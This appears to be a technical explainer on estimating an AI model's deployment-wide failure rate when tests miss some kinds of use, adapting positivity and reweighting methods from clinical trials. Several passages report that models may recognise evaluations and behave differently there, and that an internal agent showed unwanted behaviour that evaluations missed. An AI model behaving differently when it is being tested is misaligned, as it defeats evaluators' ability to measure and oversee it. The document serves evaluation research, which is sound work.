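# Estimating a deployment-wide failure rate when some inputs were never tested

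## A failure rate for all of deployment, and inputs that were never tested

The deployment-wide failure rate of an AI model is the share of all its uses that end in failure. A failure is an output, or a whole session, that meets a fixed definition of harm or misbehaviour under a fixed grading procedure. Each kind of use is weighted by how often it occurs, so if people mostly chat with the model, chat gets most of the weight. Developers want to know this rate before they release a model, and outside auditors want to check it, but neither can observe it yet. They have only tests, which usually cover some kinds of use heavily, others thinly and a few not at all. Statisticians in medicine and the social sciences call these gaps in coverage positivity violations, or overlap violations, and most of the methods for handling them come from those fields.

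The obvious estimate, the number of failures divided by the number of tests, gives the failure rate on the tests, which evaluators rarely choose to resemble ordinary use. In a post on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive conversations, OpenAI cautioned that the error rates in its evaluations were "not representative of average production traffic", because it had designed the tests to stay difficult. Difficult tests raise the estimate, and leaving out a risky kind of use lowers it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) add that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. An evaluator with only the raw average cannot tell which of these errors is the largest, or even whether the estimate is too high or too low.

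### The quantity to estimate

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that an estimate targets, including the population it refers to. Evaluation reports often don't state it. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes two estimands that evaluators tend to treat as one, accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Neither is the deployment-wide rate, because even questions similar to the benchmark's may be very different from what users type.

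Some notation helps. Let P be the distribution of inputs in deployment, so that P(x) is the share of use that consists of inputs of kind x. Let Q be the distribution of inputs in the tests. Let r(x) be the probability that the model fails on an input of kind x. The estimand is then the average failure probability over P:

overall rate = sum over all x of P(x) × r(x)

The raw test average estimates the same sum with Q(x) in place of P(x), so only the weights on the model's failure probabilities change.

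The formula assumes a fixed grading procedure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule, the sampling protocol and how testers provoke the model, as well as on the model itself. A stricter grader raises r(x) even if the model doesn't change. P must also be specified, because usage changes with new products, seasons and events. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

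In an invented example, a developer divides all expected use of a model into four non-overlapping regions. A region is a set of inputs that share stated features, such as language or session length. A step is one action by the model within a session, such as running a command.

| Region | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Rate in tests | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary chat | 70% | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.07 points |
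| B: tool sessions of 8 to 32 steps | 20% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 points |
| C: rarely tested languages | 7% | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.14 points |
| D: sessions of about 128 steps | 3% | 0 | none observed | unknown | unknown |
| All | 100% | 5,050 | 10 | 0.20% | 0.31 points plus D's part |

The raw average is 10 failures in 5,050 tests, or 0.20%. Weighted by their shares of use, regions A, B and C alone contribute 0.31 percentage points. Most of the difference comes from region C, which makes up 7% of use but only 1% of the tests. The 0.31 is also uncertain, because nearly half of it comes from a single failure in region C's 50 tests. If that session had passed, the figure would be 0.17.

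### What the tests leave open

Call an input covered if Q gives it some weight and uncovered if Q gives it none. The sum that defines the overall rate then splits into two parts:

overall rate = (covered share × covered rate) + (uncovered share × uncovered rate)

Both shares are fractions of deployment use, and each rate is an average over its own part of that use. In the example, the covered share is 97% and the uncovered share is 3%. The covered rate is 0.31% divided by 0.97, or about 0.32%. An evaluator can estimate both shares from usage records and the covered rate from the tests, but the tests provide no evidence about the uncovered rate.

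Rearranging the identity shows that an evaluator who reports the covered rate as the overall rate is off by the uncovered share multiplied by the difference between the uncovered and covered rates. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) derives a decomposition of the same form for social-science experiments, where the bias depends on the proportion of people left out and on how much leaving them out changes the measured effect. A small uncovered share can therefore be harmless, but only if the uncovered inputs are not too different from the rest. About one in ten sessions in Region D would have to fail for it to contribute as much to the overall rate as A, B and C together.

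Tests on short sessions can't settle whether that is plausible, and there are reasons to expect long sessions to be worse. OpenAI has written that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In 2026 OpenAI also described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that showed unwanted behaviour during limited, monitored internal use. The company's existing evaluations had not captured that behaviour. Both accounts are reasons to worry about a region like D, but neither includes a failure rate that could be used to fill in its row of the table.

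### Why a clean test record sets no limit by itself

Even many tests without a failure need not put any ceiling on the deployment-wide failure rate, and a short construction shows why.

Suppose one model never fails, and another fails on every input that Q cannot produce and on no others. Both pass every test drawn from Q, however many the evaluator runs, so no statistical method can use the results to tell them apart. In deployment, the first model has a failure rate of zero. The second has a failure rate equal to the uncovered share, which is 3% if only region D is uncovered and 100% if the tests and deployment have no inputs in common. Any upper limit that the evaluator derives from the tests has to hold for both models, so it cannot be lower than the uncovered share.

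Even the 3% ceiling assumes that an input fails as often in deployment as it does in a test. Without that assumption, a third model could pass every test and then fail at every use after release, including ordinary chat. The ceiling would then be 100%, even if the tests covered every input.

A clean test record therefore limits the deployment-wide failure rate only if we also assume a link between the tests and deployment. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about time in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. If the probability of an unseen kind of failure could change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, past draws would provide no information about the next one. Running more tests addresses a separate problem, sampling noise. Kaur calculates that if a model has a 1% harm rate, requiring 299 clean tests keeps the chance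 of wrongly certifying it below 5%. This holds for the distribution the tests came from, and Kaur lists the match between test inputs and deployment as a separate requirement.

### Positivity, and the patients missing from trials

Region D violates positivity, the condition that every kind of input that occurs in deployment must have had some chance of entering the tests. The same problem is well documented in medicine. Doctors prescribe a drug to all sorts of people with a disease, but much of what they know about its safety comes from trials, which often explicitly exclude people with severe frailty.

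Wightman, Butterly and colleagues (2025), in *Frailty in randomized controlled trials of glucose-lowering therapies for type 2 diabetes*, reanalysed individual records from 34 trials with 25,208 participants. They scored frailty from 0 to 1 by dividing a person's number of health deficits by the number of deficits the trial recorded. In the median trial, only 0.5% of participants scored above 0.3. People above 0.4 were generally absent, even from trials that focused on older patients or people with kidney impairment. Yet each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with about twice the rate of serious adverse events, whichever treatment the participant received.

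The average rate of serious events in those trials thus comes from fairly robust people, so a doctor who quotes it to a patient with an index of 0.5 is giving the risk for people more robust than that patient. The doctor could assume that the doubling continues up the scale, and it may, but the trials had almost no patients in that range to confirm it.

Use also tends to spread beyond the group that researchers studied. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, an article on heart failure, cites a US study in which prescriptions of the drug spironolactone rose sevenfold after a favourable trial. In 31% of cases the patient did not meet the trial's criteria, because of high creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function) or high potassium. Some of these patients therefore already had high potassium, a known complication of the drug.

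Testing an AI model on an input is like enrolling a patient in a trial. The input's features correspond to the patient's characteristics, and a failure corresponds to an adverse event. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, state the condition for trials formally: for every combination of relevant characteristics found in the target population, the probability of taking part in the trial must be above zero. In the notation used here, Q(x) must be above zero wherever P(x) is.

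Li and colleagues' testing procedure has a stronger requirement: the ratio P(x)/Q(x) must be known and must stay below a fixed limit. The limit rules out regions that the tests reach only very rarely. They note that a tester can guarantee the limit by drawing a fixed fraction of inputs from P. If the developer in the example had drawn a tenth of its 5,050 tests at random from deployment use, and had been able to run them, about 15 would have landed in region D.

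Researchers can check positivity only on features that were recorded. Wightman and colleagues obtained individual records for 103 trials, but could not score frailty in 66 of them because those trials had collected no data on patients' functional limitations. Similarly, a developer who does not log session length would not know that region D was empty.

### Gaps that more tests can fill, and gaps that they cannot

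Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two reasons a cell in the data can be empty. In a structural violation, which they call deterministic, some group could never have received the treatment under study. They describe this as a problem of identifiability, because even unlimited data of the same kind would leave the cell empty and the answer undetermined. In a practical violation, which they call stochastic, the group could have received the treatment, but the sample happened to contain no such case. They describe this as a problem of estimability.

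An evaluator cannot tell from the data alone which kind they are facing; that requires background knowledge. Zivich and colleagues give an illustrative sample in which one group has 15 members, all treated. The same sample could have come from a population where members of that group cannot go untreated, or from one where each has a 1% chance of going untreated. In the second population, a group of 15 would contain no untreated member about 86% of the time.

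In the running example, suppose that the developer's test software ends every session after 32 steps. Region D is then a structural violation, because no number of tests on that software would include a session of 128 steps. The developer would have to build something new to get one. Real pipelines have similar limits. Williams and colleagues re-ran real ChatGPT conversations with unreleased models, which is about as close to deployment as testing gets, but they left out conversations with file attachments because their processing could not handle them. They also excluded enterprise and API traffic. They say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

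The violation in region C is practical. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (Xu, Gruber and van der Laan, 2026) counts a violation as practical when the relevant cases are extremely rare in the data as well as when they are missing, and 50 tests are very few for 7% of use. Another thousand tests in those languages would largely fix the problem. A region can also go untested by chance. If it accounts for one test in 5,050 on average, there is a 37% probability that it won't appear in 5,050 tests.

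More tests can fill practical gaps only when there are few regions. With 50 languages, 20 types of task and 10 bands of session length, there are 10,000 combinations, almost twice the number of tests in the example. Zivich and colleagues observe that for a feature that varies continuously, a larger sample does not remove the problem at all. Every evaluation has practical gaps if the inputs are divided finely enough. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) describes two common responses, which are to restrict the target population or to restrict the set of relevant characteristics. Here, the second would mean merging region D into region B and calling both "tool sessions". The gap would disappear from the table, but the developer would be assuming that session length has no effect on failure.

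### Covering a region is only half of the requirement

Even if the developer tested every region, the results would apply to deployment only if tested and deployed inputs with the same recorded features fail equally often. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. Dahabreh and colleagues describe it as a strong, untestable assumption that researchers have to defend with knowledge of the subject.

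It can fail because of unrecorded features. The 50 tests in region C might be translations of English prompts, while real users in those languages write in slang and switch to English halfway through a sentence. It can also fail because the test itself changes behaviour. In trials this is the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they are in a study, and Dahabreh and colleagues have to assume it is absent.

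Language models may have a version of the same problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled as evaluations 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests and 5.38% of those from production. The model therefore has the information it would need to behave differently in tests. This does not prove that it fails less often in them, since separate copies of the model did the labelling after the fact and relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions. In the same study, the largest errors in forecasting GPT-5.4's failure rates came mainly from differences between the test and real environments, and less from changes in what users asked. When the inputs are already close to real use, exchangeability may be the more serious worry.

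Recording more features makes exchangeability more plausible, because the evaluator then compares like with like, but it also creates more empty cells. If a feature is unrelated to failure, the tests do not need to cover it. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of a trial run only in certain places, where the results can still apply elsewhere if location is unrelated to the outcome once other characteristics are equal.

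Recording more information cannot fix a structural gap. Huang's example is a cash-grant experiment in Uganda, open only to people who had written an application and passed a screening. Researchers could measure motivation perfectly and still learn nothing about unmotivated people, because none took part. Similarly, a developer can know the exact number of steps in every deployed session and still have no evidence of how often sessions in region D fail.

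### Three ways to answer

Importance weights count each test according to how common its kind of input is in deployment. They can correct the balance among regions A, B and C, but region D has no tests to weight. Statisticians have three main ways to handle this gap. Trimming means dropping the region and reporting a rate that is labelled as covering only the remaining 97% of use. Extrapolation means fitting an outcome model, a function that predicts the failure rate from features such as session length, and using it to estimate region D's rate. Bounding means reporting the whole range of overall rates that the data and the stated assumptions allow.

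## Comparing tested inputs with deployment use, and reweighting them

In the running example, the developer already has a table of four regions, with each region's share of use and number of tests. A real evaluator has to build that table from records of the tests and records of what users do. The evaluator has to choose the unit that the failure rate counts and the features that define the regions, then estimate each region's share of use and count the tests there.

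### Building the table of regions

A failure rate can be counted per prompt, per response or per session, and the choice can change the rate severalfold. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts (1.2%) led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be from 0.24% (one bad response for each flagged prompt) to 1.2% (all five). Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response.

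Test settings also affect the measured failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared two ways of running about 90 safety prompts. One took three responses per prompt at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. The other took many responses per prompt and included higher temperatures. Models with similar scores on the first test could have quite different failure rates on the second. To estimate the deployment rate, evaluators should therefore sample responses at the settings users get.

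For agents, the natural unit is often the session, which the running example uses. The unit also determines how large a gap looks. In every 100 sessions, the 3 in region D contain about 384 steps. If sessions in region B average 20 steps, the 20 sessions there contain 400. Region D is therefore a small share of sessions but has nearly as many steps as region B, so the gap would be much larger for an evaluator estimating a failure rate per step.

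A feature belongs in the table if it could change the failure rate and its mix differs between testing and deployment. Language is a plausible candidate. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested ten models on versions of the same prompts in 12 Indic languages, and the safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. That figure measures consistency, so it is weak evidence of how much higher the failure rate is in any one language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports on a multilingual testing exercise, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, with the size of the gap depending on the type of harm. The two results are compatible because a model can fail on different prompts in each language while failing about equally often overall. They are a good reason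 to record language, but the developer can't use them to determine the failure rate in region C.

To estimate the shares of use, the evaluator needs a sample of deployment records and a way to label them. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have each used a language model to label about a million conversations by work task, and Microsoft has done the same with about 200,000. All three used categories from O\*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and work activities, but reported results at different levels of detail.

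Outside auditors have much less usage data. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes a search of public data for real conversations across a wide range of work activities. The retrieved conversations covered only 12.5% of the activities in Anthropic's published usage statistics, and those activities account for 31.3% of the usage. Part of the shortfall comes from the search method, which favoured accurate matches over finding every match. Published statistics are also incomplete. Anthropic's include a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations or came from at least 5 accounts, so the rarest uses are missing from the estimate of deployment as well as from the tests.

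Small errors in the shares are usually tolerable. If region C were 8% of use instead of 7%, at the same 2% failure rate, the overall rate would rise by 0.02 percentage points. Labelling mistakes can be worse if they affect only the tests or only the deployment records, because a difference in labelling can then look like a difference in coverage. Running the same classifier over both helps prevent this.

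The number of tests may also overstate how much information they provide. Kaur points out that benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and that responses to similar prompts tend to fail together. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 50 tests in region C came from five templates with ten prompts each, and ρ were 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 26 independent tests. The calculations below assume all tests are independent.

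### Sorting regions into three groups

Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, study how to apply a trial's findings to a wider group of patients. They divide these patients into well-represented, underrepresented and unrepresented groups. Deployment inputs can be sorted the same way, into well-covered, thinly covered and uncovered regions.

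The unrepresented group consists of people the trial's known rules exclude, such as those below a minimum age. For everyone else, Lu and Basu use the person's characteristics to estimate the probability that they would have entered the trial and received each treatment. People whose probability falls below a threshold are underrepresented. The threshold is hard to choose directly, so Lu and Basu choose the proportion of the target population that should remain in the well-represented group, which determines the threshold.

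Lu and Basu applied the method to a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, with a target population of 166,270 people from US treatment records. The trial's rules excluded 3,071 of them (2%), who were under 18 or pregnant. Another 13,487 (8%) were underrepresented, including 4,456 Black people aged 55 to 64 who did not inject drugs or depend on other drugs. Because Lu and Basu had decided in advance to keep 90%, the 8% is the remainder after the trial's exclusions and not an independent finding about how many patients had too little data.

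The same applies in the running example, where region C has far fewer tests relative to its share of use than A or B. A and B together make up exactly 90% of use, so a developer who keeps 90% would classify C as thinly covered, while one who keeps 97% would classify it as well covered with the same 50 tests. The precision in each region is therefore also worth checking. With one failure in 50 tests, an exact 95% confidence interval for region C's failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, which is too wide for the estimate to be stable.

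Lu and Basu keep the underrepresented and unrepresented groups apart because they have different problems. The little evidence on the underrepresented group makes the overall estimate very noisy, while any figure for the unrepresented group has to come from additional assumptions. Suppose that the developer merged regions C and D into a single region called "sparse". It would have 10% of use, 50 tests and a failure rate of 2%. It would look thinly covered, and nothing in the table would show that all 50 tests came from C. (Lu and Basu then vary assumptions about both groups, which is a form of sensitivity analysis.)

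### Reweighting the tests

Once the table exists, the evaluator can correct for tests that over-sample some regions and under-sample others. The importance weight of an input is its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the tests:

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) turns the overall rate, an average over deployment, into an average over the tests:

sum of P(x) × r(x) = sum of Q(x) × w(x) × r(x)

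This works only if Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) is, which is the positivity condition again. Multiplying each test's result y (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) by its weight and averaging over the n tests gives an estimate of the right-hand side.

When there are only a few distinct regions, stratification is simpler than reweighting and gives the same result. The evaluator computes the failure rate in each region, multiplies it by the region's share of use and adds the results. The figure of 0.31 points for regions A, B and C in the earlier table comes from this calculation. The weights show how much each test counts in it.

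| Region | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight of each test | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary chat | 70% | 79.2% | 0.88 | 5% |
| B: tool sessions of 8 to 32 steps | 20% | 19.8% | 1.01 | 9% |
| C: rarely tested languages | 7% | 1.0% | 7.07 | 86% |
| D: sessions of about 128 steps | 3% | 0% | undefined | undefined |

One failure in region C counts as much as eight in region A. Region D's weight is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

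A common variant, called the self-normalised or Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In the example, the weights add up to 4,898.5, which is 97% of 5,050, so the result is 0.32% instead of 0.31%. The 0.32% figure is the covered rate from the previous section. A developer who reported 0.31% as the overall rate would be implicitly assuming that long sessions (region D) never fail, or, with 0.32%, that they fail as often as everything else.

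The average weight is also a useful check for untested inputs. Hofstede (2026), in *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, notes that analysts commonly report it and expect a value close to 1. Here it is 0.97, and the missing 0.03 is region D's share. This check works only if the developer computes the shares from all of deployment. If the developer had used only short sessions, the average would be 1 and the check would not reveal the untested region.

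Evaluators can also estimate weights without dividing the inputs into regions. They pool the tests with a sample of deployment records and train a classifier to predict which source an input came from. Then:

w(x) = (probability of deployment / probability of test) × (number of tests / number of deployment records)

With 5,050 tests and 5,050 deployment records, region C would contain about 354 records and 50 tests, which gives the same weight of 7.07. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) used a classifier of this kind to compare patients in different hospitals. Such a classifier can handle continuous features such as session length, but the weights are then only as accurate as the classifier.

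### How much precision is left

Reweighting makes the estimate refer to the right mix of inputs, at a cost in precision. If the tests are independent, the variance of the stratified estimate is a sum over regions:

variance = sum of (share of use)² × rate × (1 − rate) / (number of tests in the region)

For the example, this gives a standard error of about 0.15 points, roughly half of the 0.31-point estimate. Region C accounts for about 86% of the variance but only 7% of use, so adding thousands of tests in ordinary chat would barely reduce the standard error.

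The formula divides by the number of tests in each region, so the estimate becomes much less precise as a region's chance of being tested approaches zero. If region C's true failure rate is 2%, running 500 tests there instead of 50 would reduce the standard error of the whole estimate to 0.07 points. With only 5 tests, the standard error would be 0.44 points, which is larger than the estimate itself, and with none the formula is undefined.

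A better weighting scheme cannot avoid this problem. Lu and Basu derive a lower bound on the variance of any estimator in a broad class that makes no strong assumptions about outcomes. If h(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x in the combined data comes from the trial, the bound contains the term (1 − h(x))² / h(x), multiplied by the variability of the outcome. As h(x) approaches zero for some group in the target population, the bound goes to infinity. An analyst can avoid the bound by changing the question (for instance, by dropping that group), accepting some bias by capping large weights, or assuming something about how outcomes depend on x.

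Analysts often summarise the loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example it is about 3,612, compared with 5,050 actual tests. That seems reassuring, but the figure has two weaknesses.

First, the effective sample size ignores region D, because the formula adds up weights over the tests and D has no tests. If long sessions were 30% of deployment instead of 3%, and A, B and C kept their relative sizes, the effective sample size would still be 3,612. Hofstede gives an extreme case from causal inference, in which the treated and untreated groups have no characteristics in common. All the weights then equal 1, so one version of the effective sample size equals the full sample size. In Hofstede's simulations,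 moving the two groups apart first reduced this measure, then raised it again as the overlap disappeared.

Second, the formula assumes that outcomes are equally variable everywhere. Outcomes vary much more in a region with a 2% failure rate than in one with a 0.1% rate, and in the example, region C has both the highest failure rate and the largest weights. Hofstede recommends instead comparing the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an ideal study. A random sample of about 1,340 covered sessions would estimate the covered rate as precisely as the developer's 5,050 tests do, so the formula's figure of 3,612 is too high by a factor of almost three.

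The standard error depends heavily on a single test result. If the one failure in region C had by chance been a pass, the estimated variance there would be zero, and the standard error would fall from 0.15 to 0.06 points, making the estimate look more precise.

### Combining weights with an outcome model

An evaluator can reduce the noise by adding an outcome model. Let m(x) be the failure rate that it predicts for inputs of kind x. The combined estimate is:

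sum of P(x) × m(x), plus the average over the tests of w(x) × (y − m(x))

The first part applies the model's predictions to the deployment mix. The second part uses the weighted tests to correct the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts the observed rates for A and B but only 1% for region C. The first part is then 0.24 points for the three covered regions. Region C had one failure, but the model predicted half a failure. The difference, weighted by 7.07, adds 0.07 points and brings the total back to 0.31.

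Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because with enough data it gives the right answer if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. Adding the outcome model can also make the estimate much more precise. In one of Lu and Basu's simulations, with a trial of about 1,000 people, it reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.71 to about 0.13. That outcome model had the correct form, which an evaluator can't count on.

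Ulichney and Coston developed a version of reweighting that predicts how a fixed model will perform in a new setting before anyone has observed outcomes there. It needs graded examples from the old setting and ungraded inputs from the new one, which is close to what an AI developer with usage records has. They tested it on hospital records with simulated outcomes. In all three hospitals with unusual patients, it had the least bias of the methods they compared. In further simulations, every method became increasingly biased when the relationship between patients' features and outcomes changed between settings.

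Region D has no tests with which to correct the model, so the second part of the formula does nothing there and the estimate is whatever the model predicts. Despite its name, a "doubly robust" estimator does not safeguard against this lack of data. Ulichney and Coston explicitly assume that the weights have an upper limit, which rules out a region like D.

### How far real benchmarks are from real use

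Some evidence indicates how large these gaps are for real AI benchmarks, but none of it provides a full set of importance weights.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another, depending on whether Kaur compared their words or their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but only about 0.055 to the real queries. This supports the claim that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary chat, which is unsurprising because they consist of harmful requests.

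It supports little beyond that. The conversations date from 2023 and contain mostly ordinary use. Kaur notes that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to check this against. Ordinary queries also vary so much that they would have low similarity to almost anything, including one another. On the distance measures that Kaur used as a check, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chat data. An evaluator also can't use an average similarity to work out which inputs need more weight, or how much.

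Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, come closer to an actual reweighting by proposing to multiply the failure rate in each category of harm by how common that category is in real use. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from the benchmark AIR 2024, and category frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. They also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% relied on isolated, single-turn interactions, which leaves long sessions untested in those benchmarks.

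| Category | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Implied failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column here follows from the inputs Yu and colleagues list. Their own table gives different results for violence and sexual content because it swaps the frequencies of those two categories in the final step.

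Violence looks like the model's weakest category on the benchmark alone, but after weighting, sexual content accounts for about six times as many failures as violence. This is stratification with harm category as the only feature, and it assumes that within each category the model fails as often on benchmark prompts as on real ones. That assumption is doubtful because benchmark prompts are usually requests that a model clearly ought to refuse, while real queries about sex or violence include fiction and health questions that it may be right to answer. The calculation also assumes that AIR 2024 and WildChat define the categories the same way, and that WildChat's users resemble Claude's.

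So the implied total, about 1% of all queries, isn't a credible deployment rate. The change in ranking is more robust. If the frequencies are roughly right, the ranking would change back only if the benchmark exaggerated the failure rate for sexual content about six times as much as for violence. Yu and colleagues say they aimed to show this kind of qualitative change, not to estimate risk precisely.

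Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement for agents in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*. They used a language model to match the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks to the occupations and activities in O\*NET. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the tasks were in management and 0.3% in legal work, although most of the work in both fields is digital. However, the study compared the benchmarks with employment, and an evaluator needs to compare them with deployment. If people mostly use agents for programming, the benchmarks may be closer to real use than these figures suggest.

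Coverage figures also depend on what counts as covered. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks covered 35 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities (85.4%). *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that only 24 had any coverage. Neither figure shows that the tests are relevant to the activities. In the study of 452 benchmarks, 21 were matched to "Assisting and Caring for Others", but nine of these are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. An evaluator who relied on the activity label would still record caring work as covered.

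The evidence on languages is less precise, but it also suggests a mismatch between tested inputs and deployment use. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asia, describes existing safety benchmarks as mostly English-centric and says that multilingual ones rely mainly on translated English datasets, which may differ from what speakers of those languages ask. Developers who have production traffic can avoid much of this mismatch by replaying that traffic.

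### How finely to divide the inputs

The MMLU case shows how a coarse region can hide a gap. In the running example, suppose the developer had not recorded language, so regions A and C formed a single chat region. That region would have 77% of use, 4,050 tests and 5 failures, a rate of 0.12%. The estimate for all covered use would fall from 0.31 to about 0.20 points, and its standard error from 0.15 to about 0.06. The estimate would be lower and apparently more precise only because the table no longer showed that one group of users had very few tests.

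As the evaluator divides the inputs more finely, the combinations of features soon outnumber the tests, so some combinations have no tests. Text embeddings describe each input by hundreds of numbers, so almost no deployed prompt has an exact match among the tests. Every region then looks untested unless the evaluator decides how similar a test and a prompt must be to count as a match.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that the difficulty can remain even with plenty of data. They studied treated and untreated groups, but the result also applies to tests and deployment. Strict overlap, a stronger version of positivity that rules out extreme weights, requires that when the two groups are pooled, the probability that an input is a test lies between η and 1 − η for every combination of features. They prove that this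 condition limits how much the two groups can differ in their average features, and that the limit tightens as the number of features grows.

Suppose there are equal numbers of tests and deployment records, η = 0.1, and the features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. With p features, the average difference between the two groups can be at most 2.67 / √p, which is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. With very many independent features, strict overlap therefore requires tests and deployment to be almost identical on nearly all of them. Strongly correlated features are an exception because they contain less separate information.

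The same paper provides a practical check, because under strict overlap no classifier can tell the two groups apart with an accuracy above 1 − η. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, and its error rates implied an accuracy of about 97% on an equal mix of traditional tests and production traffic, so η could be at most about 3%.

Such a result is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong. Some of the separation may come from test inputs that no user would ever send, which waste effort but don't leave any deployment inputs untested. Some may come from features that don't affect failure, possibly including formatting. D'Amour and colleagues show that if a short summary of the features captures every systematic difference between the groups, overlap on that summary is enough. An evaluator therefore has good reason to prefer a few features that plausibly affect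 failure over hundreds that merely describe the text.

The test results are of limited help in deciding how to divide inputs into regions. A developer could split region A into two halves by topic and compare their failure rates, but region A had only four failures in 4,000 tests. Even if all four fell in the same half, the two halves could still have the same failure rate, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

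## Trimming: reporting a rate for the covered inputs only

To trim an estimate, the evaluator decides how well the tests must cover a region, drops every region below that level from both the tests and the deployment shares, and rescales the remaining shares to add up to 100%. In the running example, dropping region D (sessions of about 128 steps) gives the covered rate of 0.32%, which applies to 97% of use. Also dropping region C (rarely tested languages) leaves 90% of use and an estimate of 0.17% / 0.90 = 0.19%.

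The second figure is lower, and its standard error is 0.06 points instead of 0.15, but only because it excludes 7% of the model's use. The model itself is the same. D'Amour and colleagues note that trimming changes the estimand unless the quantity of interest is constant. Here that would mean that the model fails equally often on the dropped inputs and the remaining ones.

### Where to cut

Most trimming rules come from studies that compare treated and untreated people. These rules use the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. If almost everyone of some type is treated, or almost no one is, there are few people to compare. An evaluator can borrow these rules by pooling the tests with a sample of deployment records. The score is then the probability that a pooled input of a given kind came from the tests.

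Fixed-threshold trimming keeps only the units whose score is between a cut-off α and 1 − α. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009) recommends a rule of thumb of 0.1 to 0.9, which approximates the most precise choice for a wide range of distributions. The estimand is the average over the units kept.

The cut-off of 0.1 doesn't transfer well to AI evaluation, because the score depends on how many deployment records the evaluator pools. With 5,050 records, one for each test, region C has a score of 0.12 and stays in. With 50,500 records, even region B (tool sessions of 8 to 32 steps) has a score of only 0.09 and drops out, despite its 1,000 tests. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) warns about this problem in treatment studies, where a fixed cut-off can remove most of the sample if one group is much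 larger than the other.

A limit on the importance weight avoids the problem, because the weight depends only on the shares of use and of tests. A limit of 10 keeps region C, whose weight is 7.07, but a limit of 5 drops it. Any limit drops region D. The evaluator needs only an upper limit, since inputs that the tests over-represent get small weights, which do no harm. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) derives a one-sided rule of this kind for studies that estimate effects only for the people who were treated, which is the closest match to estimating a failure rate only for deployment.

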